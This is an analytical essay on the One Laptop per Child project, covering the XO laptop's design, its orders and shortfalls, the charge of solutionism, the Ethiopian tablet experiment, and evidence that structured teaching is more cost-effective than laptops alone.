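# One Laptop per Child, failed digital development projects and the charge of solutionism

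## What One Laptop per Child was and what solutionism means

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) was a non-profit project that set out in 2005 to give every schoolchild in the developing world a cheap, rugged laptop. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, who had co-founded the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), planned to sell the machines in bulk to education ministries, which would hand them out free, as they did textbooks. OLPC designed its own laptop, the XO, and sold it to governments from 2007. The project reached only a small fraction of the children it aimed to reach, and it stopped designing hardware in 2014. Critics now treat it as a standard example of solutionism, the habit of approaching a social problem as though a technical product could solve it.

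### The plan and the machine

Negroponte announced the idea of a $100 laptop at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2005, when a typical laptop cost more than $1,000. Later that year, in a lecture at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he explained how he planned to reach that price. Sales, marketing, distribution and profit made up about half the price of an ordinary laptop, and a non-profit that dealt only with ministries would have none of those costs. The display accounted for half of the remainder, and he thought his engineers could get it down to $35. MIT Technology Review's *From the Editor* (2005) lists two further savings, free Linux software in place of Microsoft Windows and flash memory in place of a hard drive. Negroponte told governments that the price would float and might start at $115.20, then only go down, so he did not strictly promise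 $100.

In *One laptop per child*, an article for *The Economist*, Negroponte (2005) promised the machine for late 2006 and set an eventual goal of one for each of the world's more than 1 billion schoolchildren. He and Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, unveiled a prototype in Tunis in November 2005, according to *$100 Laptop Nears Launch* (Schadt, 2006). Full production began two years after the unveiling.

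Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma (2009), in *One Laptop Per Child*, criticise the project as a whole but credit the XO's designers with a good grasp of physical conditions in poor rural schools. The shell keeps out dirt and moisture, and the laptop has no motor-driven parts to break. The screen pivots and flips over, and it shows colour indoors and a monochrome image that a child can read in bright sunlight. Computerworld put the intended power draw at 2 to 4 watts, compared with 10 or more for a conventional laptop. Movable antennas let the laptops form a mesh network, in which each machine passes data to its neighbours, so that a whole village could in principle share one internet connection. The software, called Sugar, replaced files and folders with a journal of what the child had done. A special key displayed a program's code so that children could tinker with it. This feature came from constructionism,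 the theory of Negroponte's colleague Seymour Papert that children learn best by making things.

Some of the laptop's best-known features were dropped or fell short of what was planned. The hand crank of the early design became a separate accessory that produced about a quarter of the power its designers had hoped for, and fewer than a thousand were made. *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?* (Warschauer and Ames, 2010) reports that the mesh networking was so buggy and so little used that developers removed it from a later release of Sugar. The battery lasted a couple of hours, although OLPC had advertised that it would last all day.

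### Orders, prices and buyers

OLPC did not want to sell to individuals or single schools. In September 2005 TechNewsWorld reported from an MIT conference that ministries would have to order at least a million laptops. The minimum reflected Negroponte's wish for orders large enough to change a supplier's plans, which mattered more to him than bulk discounts. In his Carnegie Council lecture, he gave the example of a maker of projector chips that had no interest in producing a small, cheap, slightly imperfect one. The company reconsidered when he said he needed 150 million a year.

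Ministries were harder to persuade. Warschauer and Ames found that none accepted OLPC's minimum order of one million laptops, and few accepted the reduced minimum of 250,000 that it set in April 2007. OLPC later dropped the requirement.

The price did not fall to $100 either. Warschauer and Ames give $188 per laptop in a bulk order, and Kraemer and colleagues cite the $199 listed on OLPC's website. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that governments ended up paying roughly $200. These prices exclude teacher training and upkeep. Negroponte had spread the $100 over five years, or $20 per child per year, and thought most countries could fund that themselves. At $188 per laptop, the annual figure is nearly $38. Rwanda, one of the countries that joined, was spending about $109 a year on each primary pupil.

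Negroponte wanted to launch in five or six very large countries and named Egypt, Nigeria, Brazil, China, India and Thailand, but most of the countries that bought laptops were not on his list. Brazil, Nigeria and Libya each committed early to a million laptops, and all three commitments fell through. Kraemer and colleagues trace Nigeria's withdrawal partly to the price. Libyan officials worried about the lack of Windows and of direct support from OLPC. Subsidies from the chip maker Intel, which was promoting a rival school laptop called the Classmate, also contributed to Libya's withdrawal. The larger early purchases came from Uruguay (200,000), Peru (145,000) and Mexico (50,000). OLPC also ran a scheme in which Americans paid $399 for two laptops and gave one away. The first round sold about 167,000 machines and the second, a year later, sold 12,500.

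Peru and Uruguay kept buying laptops. Cueto and colleagues put their eventual totals at 902,000 and 585,000, with 82 percent of all XOs going to Latin America. According to Warschauer and Ames, more than 80 percent of the laptops delivered by August 2010 had gone to countries that the World Bank classed as high or upper-middle income. This differed from the original picture of laptops for the world's poorest children, although Peru did start with its own poorest regions.

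The organization shrank while these orders were still coming in. In January 2009, after its annual budget fell from $12 million to $5 million, OLPC cut about half its paid staff. In 2010 it split in two. A Foundation in Boston, led by Negroponte, handled new hardware and donated laptops, while an Association in Miami handled manufacturing and paying customers. By then commercial manufacturers were also selling small, cheap laptops, known as netbooks, in a market that OLPC had helped to create. They sold 10 million in 2008. OLPC's hardware side closed in 2014 after disappointing sales. A successor, OLPC, Inc., still operates but no longer designs or makes laptops.

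### The forecast against the deliveries

Critics usually measure all this against a forecast of 100 to 150 million laptops within about three years. It is not obvious what that number was. Warschauer and Ames word it as a total, for distribution by 2008. Kraemer and colleagues word it both ways in the same article, first as up to 150 million a year and later as 100 to 150 million by the end of 2007. Reports from the time mostly support the yearly rate:

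- In May 2005, as MIT Technology Review recounted, Negroponte spoke of building 100 to 200 million laptops every year from 2006.
- In September 2005 TechNewsWorld had him distributing 5 to 15 million within a year and producing 100 to 150 million in the second year.
- In the Carnegie Council lecture he spoke of as many as 200 million in year two. He added that the whole world's output of laptops that year was slightly below 50 million.
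- At a software conference in 2006, according to Computerwoche, he expected 7 to 10 million in 2007 and 100 million in 2008.
- Education Week (2006) reported up to 150 million by 2008, which reads as a total.
- As the launch neared, Computerworld gave 3 to 5 million for 2007 and 50 to 150 million for 2008.

So the forecast was a yearly rate, which OLPC would reach in its second year of production. Reading it as a total instead makes little difference to how the project is judged up to the end of that year, because one slow year and one year at the full rate add up to about the same number. The difference grows in later years, when a yearly rate would have meant hundreds of millions more laptops.

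On either reading, the project fell far short. Warschauer and Ames count about 1.5 million XOs delivered or ordered by August 2010, and Negroponte gave Big Think a similar figure, about 1.5 million in 31 countries. That is between 1 and 1.5 percent of the 100 to 150 million, and about half of the 3 million at the low end of the most cautious forecast for the first year alone. Counts of the final total run to about 3 million but have no firm source.

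Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, warned of this in 2005. He told TechNewsWorld that the targets were a couple of times higher than manufacturing capacity, and so high that even an amazing accomplishment would look like "an astronomical failure". He had a point, since OLPC did design a new kind of laptop and distribute well over a million of them. A missed sales forecast is also weak evidence about whether anyone learned anything from the laptops, which is the standard Negroponte chose when he called OLPC an education project and not a laptop project.

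### Solutionism and its neighbours

The critic Evgeny Morozov popularized the word solutionism in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, borrowing it from writing on architecture and planning. He uses it to mean recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer before anyone has properly asked what the problem is. Applied to OLPC, the charge is that the project turned "children in poor countries learn too little" into "children in poor countries lack laptops", which left only questions about hardware, such as screens and batteries. This objection can apply even to a product that works exactly as its designers intended.

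The complaint is older than Morozov's book. Warschauer and Ames had already placed OLPC in a long line of development schemes that tried to solve complex social problems "with overly simplistic solutions". In 2018 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, remarked in passing on a mailing list that OLPC was a clear example of solutionism. Bastien, who had worked for OLPC in Haiti for several months in 2008, replied in *One Laptop Per Child's $100 Laptop Was Going To Change The World* (2018). He had written classroom activities and designed workshops for teachers there, which doesn't fit well with the claim that OLPC cared only for hardware.

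A technological fix differs from solutionism. It is a device that deals with a problem without anyone having to change people's behaviour or reform an institution. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularized the term "technological fix" in the 1960s, largely favoured such devices. Iodized salt is a good fix because it prevents iodine deficiency without anyone having to be persuaded to eat differently, and it works because doctors had understood the deficiency first. Calling the XO a technological fix therefore leaves open whether it was a bad idea.

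Technological determinism is the belief that a technology directly produces its social effects, whoever uses it and wherever. Warschauer and Ames find it in Negroponte's view that one could give children laptops and get out of their way. Determinism makes solutionism tempting, but either can exist without the other. For example, a determinist may think that laptops will ruin schools. A ministry that knows its device needs trained teachers, and pays for the training, is still solutionist if it never asked why children were learning so little.

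Ordinary engineering optimism is the confidence that one can build a difficult thing. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Goal*, from April 2005, Negroponte said that he had acted because people irritated him by telling him his laptop wasn't possible, and that he believed "half of the solution comes from sheer resolve". Trying to build the machine tests that confidence fairly quickly, since it either works at the price or doesn't. OLPC did fairly well, coming within a factor of about two of its target price. But building the XO could not establish whether it would improve anyone's schooling.

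### When the technology comes first

Calling OLPC a technology-first project is narrower and easier to check. Such a project picks the device before studying the need, the users and the institutions that have to maintain it. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a similar case at an emergency call centre in an American city. The centre adopted software that translates text messages in 55 languages, but it can read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most of the area's Nepali speakers text almost entirely in Latin letters. People with little English do need to reach the emergency services, but the supplier and the centre had apparently not looked into how those people type.

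The strongest evidence on whether technology-first projects help anyone comes from randomized trials. These trials assign a programme by lot, so any later difference between the groups that is too large for chance was probably caused by the programme. In Peru, 567 of 956 rural primary schools were drawn to receive XOs, and the other 389 served as the comparison group. Researchers state the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread, so that they can compare tests with different scales. On a test whose scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

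A project that puts the technology first can still succeed. Cueto and colleagues summarize a study by Lakdawala and others of Peruvian schools that received internet access, apparently as much a delivery of equipment as the laptops were. Second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five, perhaps because schools needed time to find a use for the connection. The schools were not chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Careful support does not guarantee good results either. Paraguay Educa, a charity with 4,000 XO laptops in ten schools, employed fifteen full-time trainers, sent a technical team to every school each week and used feedback from its users to improve the software. Warschauer and Ames still found that most of the children used the laptops only for simple games and entertainment, and they judged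 that the programme could not grow without the backing of a much larger organization.

The order in which OLPC did things cannot by itself explain the outcome, then, and people who know the project well disagree about what does. Its defenders hold that a laptop for every child was the right idea. Others blame the lack of trained teachers, repairs, electricity and lessons that used the laptop. Those who call the project solutionist think that even a well-supported laptop would have addressed the wrong problem.

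## The case for giving every child a laptop

### Constructionism and the shared pencil

The idea behind OLPC came from Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who had argued since the late 1960s that children should have free use of computers. Morgan Ames, who spent seven months studying OLPC in Paraguay, recalls in Henry Jenkins' *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* that Negroponte often called the project Papert's life's work. Constructionism is Papert's theory of learning by making things. For example, a girl who wants to draw a hexagon in Logo, the children's programming language Papert helped develop, has to work out how far the pen must turn at each corner, and she can see from the drawing whether she was right. On this view, using a computer only to drill her in arithmetic wastes most of what it can do.

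This kind of learning takes hours of trial and error, so Papert thought each child needed their own computer. According to Warschauer and Ames, he argued that having several pupils share a computer was as inadvisable as having them share a pencil. OLPC's *Mission*, the organization's statement of its case, calculates that if 40 children share a lab of 10 computers for 50 minutes a week, each child gets only 12.5 minutes of computer time.

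The comparison between laptops and pencils fits how children use them but not their price, since a school would have its pupils share pencils if each one cost as much as a laptop. Ames points out that a pencil costs ten cents and an XO cost close to $200, and that some pupils in Paraguay could not always afford even the pencil.

### The five principles

OLPC turned the theory into rules for the governments and charities that ran its programmes. OLPC (2011) lists five core principles in its deployment guide:

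- Child ownership: each child owns the laptop and takes it home. OLPC expected children to look after their own things, and expected their families to use the laptop too.
- Low ages: the XO is for children aged 4 to 12. They do not need to read first, because OLPC held that the laptop would help them learn to.
- Saturation: every child in a place gets a laptop, so that the programme leaves nobody out.
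- Connection: the laptops link to the internet and to one another, so that children can go on learning together outside the classroom.
- Free and open software: children can study, change and share the programs they use. Hill, in *What we mean by free and open*, wanted the software to grow with the children as they pursued new ideas.

OLPC also argued that computers had not already transformed schools because there had never been enough of them in one place to reach saturation. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame any disappointing small trial on too few laptops. A trial could still achieve saturation by giving a laptop to every child in a few villages. OLPC would reply that the culture of learning changes only at scale, and it listed "immediate scale" among its conditions for success.

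Ownership and saturation also conflict in practice. Warschauer and Ames note that children who own their laptops are wholly or partly responsible for repairs. Many broken laptops went unrepaired, so their classes no longer had one for every child.

### The argument in five steps

Negroponte and Papert never set their case out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Many children in poor countries have absent or barely trained teachers, or no school at all.
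2. Training enough good teachers will take decades.
3. Children can teach themselves and one another.
4. A connected laptop gives them the means to do so.
5. Delay costs a generation of children their schooling.

So governments should hand out laptops now, and in large numbers.

Negroponte told an audience in Hong Kong in 2006 that a rural teacher might have only a sixth-grade education, and that in some countries as many as a third of teachers never came to school. *Mobile Devices for Early Literacy Intervention and Research with Global Reach*, by Breazeal, Morris and colleagues, reports that more than 57 million children have no school and another 100 million attend schools too poor to make them literate. Critics of OLPC largely accept that the need is real. But OLPC was badly placed to reach the worst-off children, because ministries distributed its laptops through schools and a child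 without a school would not get one. Negroponte's description of teachers also did not fit everywhere the laptops went. In Paraguay, Ames met many teachers who cared about their work but were overstretched and very underpaid.

The claim that teachers take decades to train also has support. Breazeal and colleagues cite projections that the world will not reach universal school attendance until 2050 and that teacher shortages will get worse. OLPC's own wording was more careful than its reputation suggests. Its *Mission* calls building schools and training teachers "perhaps the slowest way" to help, but says this work must continue alongside laptops. A ministry has to pay for both from one budget, though, and laptops are not its only quick option, so the slowness of teacher training is not enough reason to choose them. Warschauer and Ames cite Kremer and Miguel's finding that treating Kenyan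 pupils for worms, at $0.50 per pupil per year, raised school participation by 14 percent.

The boldest step is the claim that children can teach themselves. Negroponte's article for *The Economist*, *One Laptop Per Child*, starts from the fact that children learn to walk and talk without a classroom. Papert added that tens of millions of people had bought computers and learned to use them without a teacher. Negroponte also had experience in the field:

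- In 1982 he and Papert put Apple II computers in primary schools outside Dakar, in Senegal.
- Four years later they launched a larger project in Costa Rica.
- About a decade after that, Negroponte and his family gave laptops to schoolchildren in two Cambodian villages without electricity. The families used them to follow a football team and research the rice market, and the screen was the brightest light in the house.

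These projects and Sugata Mitra's Hole in the Wall experiments with public computers in India are good evidence that poor children with no experience of computers quickly learn to operate them. They are much weaker evidence that such children go on to learn reading or fractions. Negroponte called it no coincidence that computer chips had come to make up over half of Costa Rica's exports, but his article gives no evidence that the school project contributed.

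Ames also doubts the stories of self-teaching. The programmers she interviewed who called themselves self-taught had parents who bought them a computer, or someone else who answered their questions. Most of their classmates had no interest in computers. In Paraguay, she found that only about a third of pupils used their laptops much, and that over half would rather play with friends or be with their families. Warschauer and Ames add that pupils with weak reading skills or little background knowledge learn least when left to explore, because they have too much to work out at once. OLPC's intended users often had these disadvantages.

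There was evidence that laptops can help pupils learn. OLPC relied on a four-year study of 50 American schools by Saul Rockman, an educational consultant, in which 76 percent of students said they enjoyed writing more on laptops than on paper and 73 percent said they earned better grades for laptop work. These figures show only what pupils thought of their own progress. Stronger support comes from Warschauer and Ames, critics of OLPC, who conclude from earlier research that school laptop programmes improved pupils' writing and engagement and, in many cases, their test scores. But those programmes came with technical support, teacher training and a gradual, planned introduction. The best evidence for laptops therefore came from schools with working teachers, while OLPC justified sending laptops by the lack of such teachers.

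A child who is six when a government begins five years of planning will be eleven, and near the end of primary school, when it finishes. Luis Ramirez, who was lobbying for the laptops in Chile, described the dilemma in a comment on OLPC News' *One Laptop Per Child and Premature Scaling*. His government could take a risk on an unproven technology or follow the standard procedure, which might take four or five years. He said his heart was divided in two. His worry is reasonable, but the harm from a year's delay depends on how much children learn from the laptop, which nobody had measured. If they learn little, buying the laptops also harms them, because the money could have paid for something better.

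### Electricity and the argument against pilots

Negroponte thought laptops in education needed no more testing than electricity did. In a 2009 speech in Washington, which Warschauer and Ames quote at length, he asked his audience to imagine someone proposing a pilot project, careful measurement and control groups for a technology that would change the quality of life. The proposal sounds sensible, he said, until you learn that the technology is electricity. He found it "unbelievably amazing" that anyone could call the impact of laptops in education unclear.

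Nicholas Negroponte had been blunter about pilot projects before. The OLPC News article by the education researcher Robert Kozma quotes him telling the Inter-American Development Bank that "to do a pilot project is ridiculous!" At the TED conference in 2006, he said that a country wanting to try three or four thousand laptops first should go to the back of the line.

In a comment under Kozma's article, Eduardo Montez made a better case for the same conclusion. A computer is so flexible, he argued, that a whole community will find uses for it that no expert could foresee, and a study of pupils would miss most of them. His argument has some merit, since someone who judged early electric light by the candles it saved would not have foreseen the refrigerator. OLPC also wanted evaluators to look beyond test scores to things like a love of learning. Kozma replied that researchers can look for unexpected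 effects too, but that a project presented as an education project should first show some effect on education.

The comparison with electricity fails because people already knew what electricity did. By the time governments ran power lines to poor villages, households and factories in cities had been paying for electricity for decades, and anyone could see that a lamp gave light and a motor turned. It was just as plain that laptops switch on, run programs and are easy for children to operate, and no one asked for a controlled trial to prove it. But OLPC also claimed that children who had laptops would learn more. For that to happen, the laptop has to keep working, and the child has to choose to do something instructive with it and understand what is on the screen. Unlike a lamp going out, a failure in any of these can go unnoticed.

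The existing evidence about computers provided without support was also discouraging. Warschauer and Ames cite research suggesting that low-income pupils' reading and maths scores tend to fall after they get access to computers, at home or at school. A proposal to raise reading scores by buying laptops needs a trial, as would a proposal to raise them by buying electricity.

A pilot would also have been cheap. At $188 each, the 4,000 laptops that Negroponte refused to discuss would have cost about $750,000, while the million-laptop order he wanted would have cost $188 million. Kozma proposed testing the XO in a small sample of schools for several months to a full school year, with the desired results set out in advance and the findings made public. Under his plan, OLPC would then fix what had gone wrong and test again. One supporter answered that about 7,000 XOs were already in schools and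 that the videos of them looked extremely positive. OLPC News replied that it had searched OLPC's pages and asked insiders for proper reports on those schools, and had found none.

Pilots can also expose faults in the machine. The membrane on the first XO's keyboard was so thin that normal use broke it, and a third of the technical problems reported in Uruguay involved replacing it. Warschauer and Ames think more testing would have caught the fault.

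### The tablets in Ethiopia

Negroponte eventually ran an experiment on self-teaching. He told New Scientist's *One minute with... Nicholas Negroponte* (2011) that critics kept accusing him of believing you could give a child a laptop and walk away. Warschauer and Ames quote him as having said almost exactly that only a year earlier. He said that whether he had ever believed it was now secondary, because he had begun to ask himself, "What if you could?" He planned a small first trial with some human help. After that, helicopters would drop tablets into isolated villages, and trained testers would visit two years later. One possible result, he said, was "no, they cannot". This was a much better attitude to evidence than the one in his electricity speech.

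The small trial took place in two Ethiopian villages, Wonchi and Wolonchete, each about 50 miles from Addis Ababa. OLPC delivered the first tablets in February 2012, according to *Tablet as teacher* (Straziuso, 2012). About 20 children in each village took part. None had been to school, and no adult in either village could read. The tablets, ordinary Motorola models, carried literacy apps in English, partly because no suitable apps existed in Oromo, the villagers' language, and partly because parents wanted their children to learn English.

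Nobody taught the children, but the organizers provided solar chargers and showed adults how to use them. OLPC also built a hut in Wonchi where the children could use the tablets. *Tablet computers for global literacy* (2014), an account from Tufts University, whose researchers helped run the project, reports that two engineers visited twice a month to maintain the equipment and collect the usage data.

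In October 2012 Negroponte told a conference audience that one child had opened a box and switched on a tablet within four minutes. He said that the children were each using 47 apps a day within five days and singing alphabet songs within two weeks, and that within five months "they had hacked Android". MIT Technology Review's *Given Tablets but No Teachers, Ethiopian Children Teach Themselves* (2012) describes a modest hack, in which the children got the disabled camera working and found a way around software meant to stop them rearranging the desktop. In an interview after the talk, Negroponte conceded that reaching a conclusion scientists would accept would take up to two more years and a clean start in a new village. Two months later Straziuso quoted Matt Keller, who ran the programme, saying that the children had already learned more than they would in a year of kindergarten, although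 the team had not yet given them its formal tests.

Breazeal and colleagues, who included the Tufts researchers, published the results of those tests in 2016. After 12 months, a member of the American team, two local partners and a translator tested the children:

- More than half knew over 50 percent of the English words in a sample of about 20 taken from the apps.
- All but four could name ten or more letters.
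- All knew the sounds of at least two letters.
- Fourteen could read at least one simple word from a short list.

Maryanne Wolf, the Tufts reading researcher on the project, said in Scientific American's *Tablet Computers Help Children in Remote Villages Learn to Read* that three children knew the whole alphabet and could write it.

This is impressive for children who had never seen writing and had no one to practise English with, but it is a long way from reading. The study had no comparison group. That matters little for the letters, which the children would hardly have learned otherwise, but more for the claim by Breazeal and colleagues that the group "rivaled" American kindergarten pupils. The children used the tablets for about six hours a day, roughly a full school day, and nobody knows what a teacher could have done in that time. Adults in Wonchi told Straziuso that they wished the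 village had a teacher.

The results also support constructionism less than they seem to, because the Ethiopian children had no teacher but still received instruction that specialists had selected in advance. Some of the apps invited children to tinker, but the team had chosen the collection to teach letters, sounds and words in line with research on how children learn to read. In *The Curiosities of Using Mobile Devices for Literacy Instruction* (2016), Gottwald, who worked on the project, warns against assuming that the device itself teaches, and says that very few of the thousands of reading apps her team reviewed were good enough.

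No independent evaluation of the Ethiopian experiment appears to exist. Members of the project tested the children and wrote up the results. MIT News reports that the researchers had created Curious Learning, the non-profit that develops and deploys the system. The results may still be right, but a single test of 40 children by project members is not enough evidence for a plan for the 100 million children without schooling whom Negroponte hoped to reach.

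A much stronger test of the general idea came later in Tanzania, through the Global Learning XPRIZE competition. *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries* (McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, 2020) describes a 15-month independent evaluation with more than 2,000 children in 168 villages. The organizers tested the children before and after the trial. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which entered one of the five competing apps, each app went to 28 villages, and another 30 villages served as a control group that was to receive the winning app afterwards. The apps were in Swahili and came from other teams, so the trial cannot confirm what the children in Wonchi learned. But it did use a control group, which Negroponte had thought unnecessary, and it took place in villages much like the ones he wanted to reach.

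## The case that the laptop lacked the support it needed

Many people who think OLPC failed have few objections to the laptop itself and blame the lack of support for it. Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, who study the personal computer industry, made this case in 2009, when only a few hundred thousand XO laptops had been distributed.

### One part of a system

Kraemer and colleagues call the XO a "system innovation", meaning that most of its value depends on other things. A school laptop is useful only if someone can charge and repair it, it has programs in a language the child reads, and the teacher has some idea how to use it in a lesson.

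OLPC left most of this support to the governments that bought the laptops. They were to distribute the machines, train teachers to use and maintain them, and sponsor software in local languages. In some countries OLPC worked with voluntary groups, and in 2007 it signed an agreement with Brightstar, a mobile phone distributor in Miami, to help with distribution worldwide. Kraemer and colleagues judge that none of these bodies could have handled millions of laptops. They also quote an independent evaluation of Uruguay's programme, which found that the government was working hard to fund hardware but had no money to develop software and content.

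The laptop also lacked political backing. Negroponte was good at winning over presidents and ministers, but in some countries the legislature or the provinces must approve the money. Kraemer and colleagues consider a leader's promise about as binding as one made in an election campaign. Nigeria's order for a million laptops, for example, rested on a pledge by a president who then left office. Even a committed ministry needed teachers' support, because teachers decide what happens in a classroom. Peru began its programme without explaining it to the national teachers' union, which teachers probably trusted more than they did the ministry. One Peruvian teacher said that the ministry wanted pupils to use the laptops for long periods every day, but that the school had set its own rules.

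### Intel and Microsoft

OLPC also had powerful competitors in Intel and Microsoft. The XO used a processor from AMD, Intel's main rival, and ran Linux instead of Windows. It threatened to give AMD and Linux a foothold in schools that might one day buy many computers. Kraemer and colleagues describe how Intel and Microsoft first belittled the XO. Intel's Craig Barrett called it a gadget, and Microsoft's Bill Gates mocked its crank and advised people to get a decent computer.

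Computer companies then competed with OLPC. Intel brought out the Classmate in 2006, at $230 to $300, and secured deals for hundreds of thousands of them in Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan. It planned tests in at least 22 other countries and donated thousands of machines. Intel joined OLPC in July 2007 but left seven months later, after a dispute with Negroponte over non-disparagement. Microsoft offered Windows, a student version of Office and some educational programs for $3 a copy, and OLPC agreed to allow Windows on the XO because some governments insisted on it. The Taiwanese company Asustek sold more than 300,000 of its small EeePC notebooks in four months, and the larger manufacturers followed.

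This helps explain why OLPC sold so few laptops, but not how much children learned from the ones they received, which is the more important question. Still, Libya chose the Classmate, and Intel's offer included teacher training, so at least one government preferred a more expensive laptop that came with more support.

Competition may also have made support harder to build. With fewer XOs, people had less reason to write software for them or stock parts. Kraemer and colleagues warned governments that money spent on XO training and content would be wasted if OLPC disappeared. They doubted that OLPC could have avoided competing with Intel. A quieter project might have escaped Intel's notice, but it might also have failed to attract the partners and investors it needed.

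### Complementary inputs

Economists call two inputs complementary when having more of one makes the other more useful. The simplest way to write this down is to multiply them:

*G = k × H × S*

*G* is the gain in a pupil's test score. *H* is the number of laptops per pupil, from 0 to 1. *S* is the quality of support, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything the laptop needs). *k* is the gain when *H* and *S* are both 1.

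The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose *k* is 20 points on a 100-point test.

| Laptops per pupil (*H*) | Support (*S*) | Gain in points (*G*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

In the poorly supported school, doubling the laptops adds a fifth of a point, too little to notice. In the better supported school, the same purchase adds 5 points. If support were zero, it would add nothing. An extra laptop per pupil is worth *k × S*, so a ministry that knows only the price and quality of the laptop can't tell what it will get for its money.

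Support itself has several parts, which may also multiply. If electricity, repairs, training and lesson materials are each half as good as they should be, then *S* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. A government could make a real effort on all four and still see almost no effect. School computers may well work this way, but defenders of the laptop can then excuse any failure, because some kind of support will always have fallen short. Anyone who wants to test the idea has to say beforehand how much support is enough.

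The XO's design also partly determined how much support it needed, but the formula treats the laptop and its support as separate. Warschauer and Ames dispute that the machine was sound. Its screen was unique to the XO, so a repairer could not fit a generic one, and a replacement cost $65 in Paraguay. Screen replacements accounted for a quarter of the technical problems reported in Uruguay. A security system meant to deter theft wrongly locked 50,000 laptops there, and technicians had to unlock them one by one. The XO had no socket for a projector and no software for handing out or collecting work, so a teacher often had to walk round the room looking at small screens. Papert had claimed that an eight-year-old could do 90 percent of technical support and a twelve-year-old all of it, which might have been closer to the truth with a more ordinary machine.

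These faults weaken the claim that OLPC got the hardware right and only the support wrong. They do little harm to the wider argument, because most concern how the laptop fitted into a classroom or a repair shop.

### What a laptop programme costs

The total cost of ownership of a laptop is everything the owner pays over the laptop's life, including training, power, internet access, repairs and replacement. Warschauer and Ames estimate that an XO programme costs about $75 per pupil a year. That is 69 percent of the $109 a year that Rwanda was spending on each primary pupil. The laptop alone would have taken about a third of that spending.

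One source of the $75 estimate is OLE Nepal's *Per Child Cost Analysis of OLPC Project in Nepal*. OLE Nepal, a non-profit, ran a pilot with the Nepalese government from April 2009 in 26 schools, with about 2,100 pupils and teachers. The analysis put the cost of each laptop, including shipping, at $225, or $45 a year over five years. The total was $77 a year, so roughly two-fifths of the cost went on things other than the laptop. Training cost about $250 per teacher, more than the price of an XO.

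The estimate could be too high or too low. Developing lessons cost about $37 per person in the pilot, but lessons cost the same however many children use them, so with a hundred times as many users the figure would drop to 37 cents. But OLE Nepal assumed that repairs would cost 2.5 percent of the equipment's purchase price, or $5 for a $200 laptop. At Paraguayan prices, one broken screen would use up the repair money for 13 laptops. OLE Nepal also seems to have spread one year's spending on electricity, internet access and project staff over all five years. Jon Camfield, who had helped design a worksheet for costing such programmes, went through the same figures and arrived at $753 per laptop over five years, or about $151 a year, which is more than Rwanda's entire spending per pupil.

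### What else the money could buy

A programme that works can still be a bad purchase if the same money would have done more good elsewhere. That forgone benefit is called the opportunity cost. According to Kraemer and colleagues, India's education ministry gave it as the main reason for not joining OLPC, since the money could go to teachers, school facilities or other materials.

Some of the alternatives that critics proposed in 2010 have not held up. Warschauer and Ames recommended school buildings, extra teachers, textbooks and deworming, among other things. The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel, a group of researchers convened by the World Bank and other agencies, drew on more than 550 evaluations for its 2023 report, *Cost-effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning*. The panel still rates deworming a "good buy" for attendance where children carry many worms, but considers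 its effect on test scores unsettled. It rates computers, buildings, textbooks and extra teachers each a "bad buy" when supplied alone, which is good evidence for the idea of complementary inputs.

Structured pedagogy has held up much better. It gives teachers lesson plans, matching materials for pupils, practical training and regular visits from a coach, all designed to work together. The panel puts it in its highest category and notes that it works even when teachers have had little training. *How to improve education outcomes most efficiently?* (2025), a review of more than 200 evaluations in 52 countries, also places it among the most cost-effective approaches. The World Bank's *Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel* (2025) still presents the 2023 ranking. Aid agencies seem to have noticed. The Center for Global Development's *Are Aid Agencies Paying Attention to What Works in Education?*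 found that 68 percent of World Bank education projects in 2025 mentioned either structured pedagogy or teaching children by level instead of by grade, up from 12 percent between 2015 and 2019, though a mention in a project document does not prove that the idea was carried out well.

A recent randomized trial provides similar evidence. Andersen, Graffy and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Reader*, tested a structured reading programme in low-fee private schools in Ghana. After nine months it raised scores by 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. According to J-PAL's *Structured Teaching and Targeted Remediation to Improve Reading Skills in Ghana*, first-grade classes received partly scripted lessons, workbooks, teacher training, and a smartphone app for coaching and tracking progress. Technology was thus one part of a package built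 around the teacher. Private schools may be easier to work with than state schools, and one trial can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Kenya's national structured programme, Tusome, cost about $8 per pupil a year, according to the World Bank's *How to boost learning in low-income countries*. A ministry could provide something like Tusome for nine children for the $75 that the XO programme would cost for one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tusome was large, while Nepal's programme was a small pilot, and pilots are expensive. The World Bank puts the cost of one in Guinea, which taught children by level, at $87 per pupil. But most of the XO programme's cost was hardware, which does not get much cheaper with scale. Even without any support, a $188 laptop used for five years costs almost five times as much per year as Tusome.

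### How to tell whether support was the problem

If missing support was the problem, the same laptop should raise learning once schools get that support. Comparing supported laptops with unsupported ones would not show this, because structured pedagogy raises scores even without laptops. A school with laptops and good coaching might do well because of the coaching.

The formula needs a correction for the same reason. As it stands, a well-supported teacher whose pupils have no laptops achieves nothing, which is plainly false. Adding a term for what support does by itself gives:

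*G = (a × S) + (k × H × S)*

Here *a* is the gain from full support without laptops. A proper test would have four groups of schools, which receive laptops alone, support alone, both or neither. Laptops and support are complementary if laptops raise scores more in supported schools than in unsupported ones. A ministry would also want to know whether the extra gain is worth the price of the laptops.

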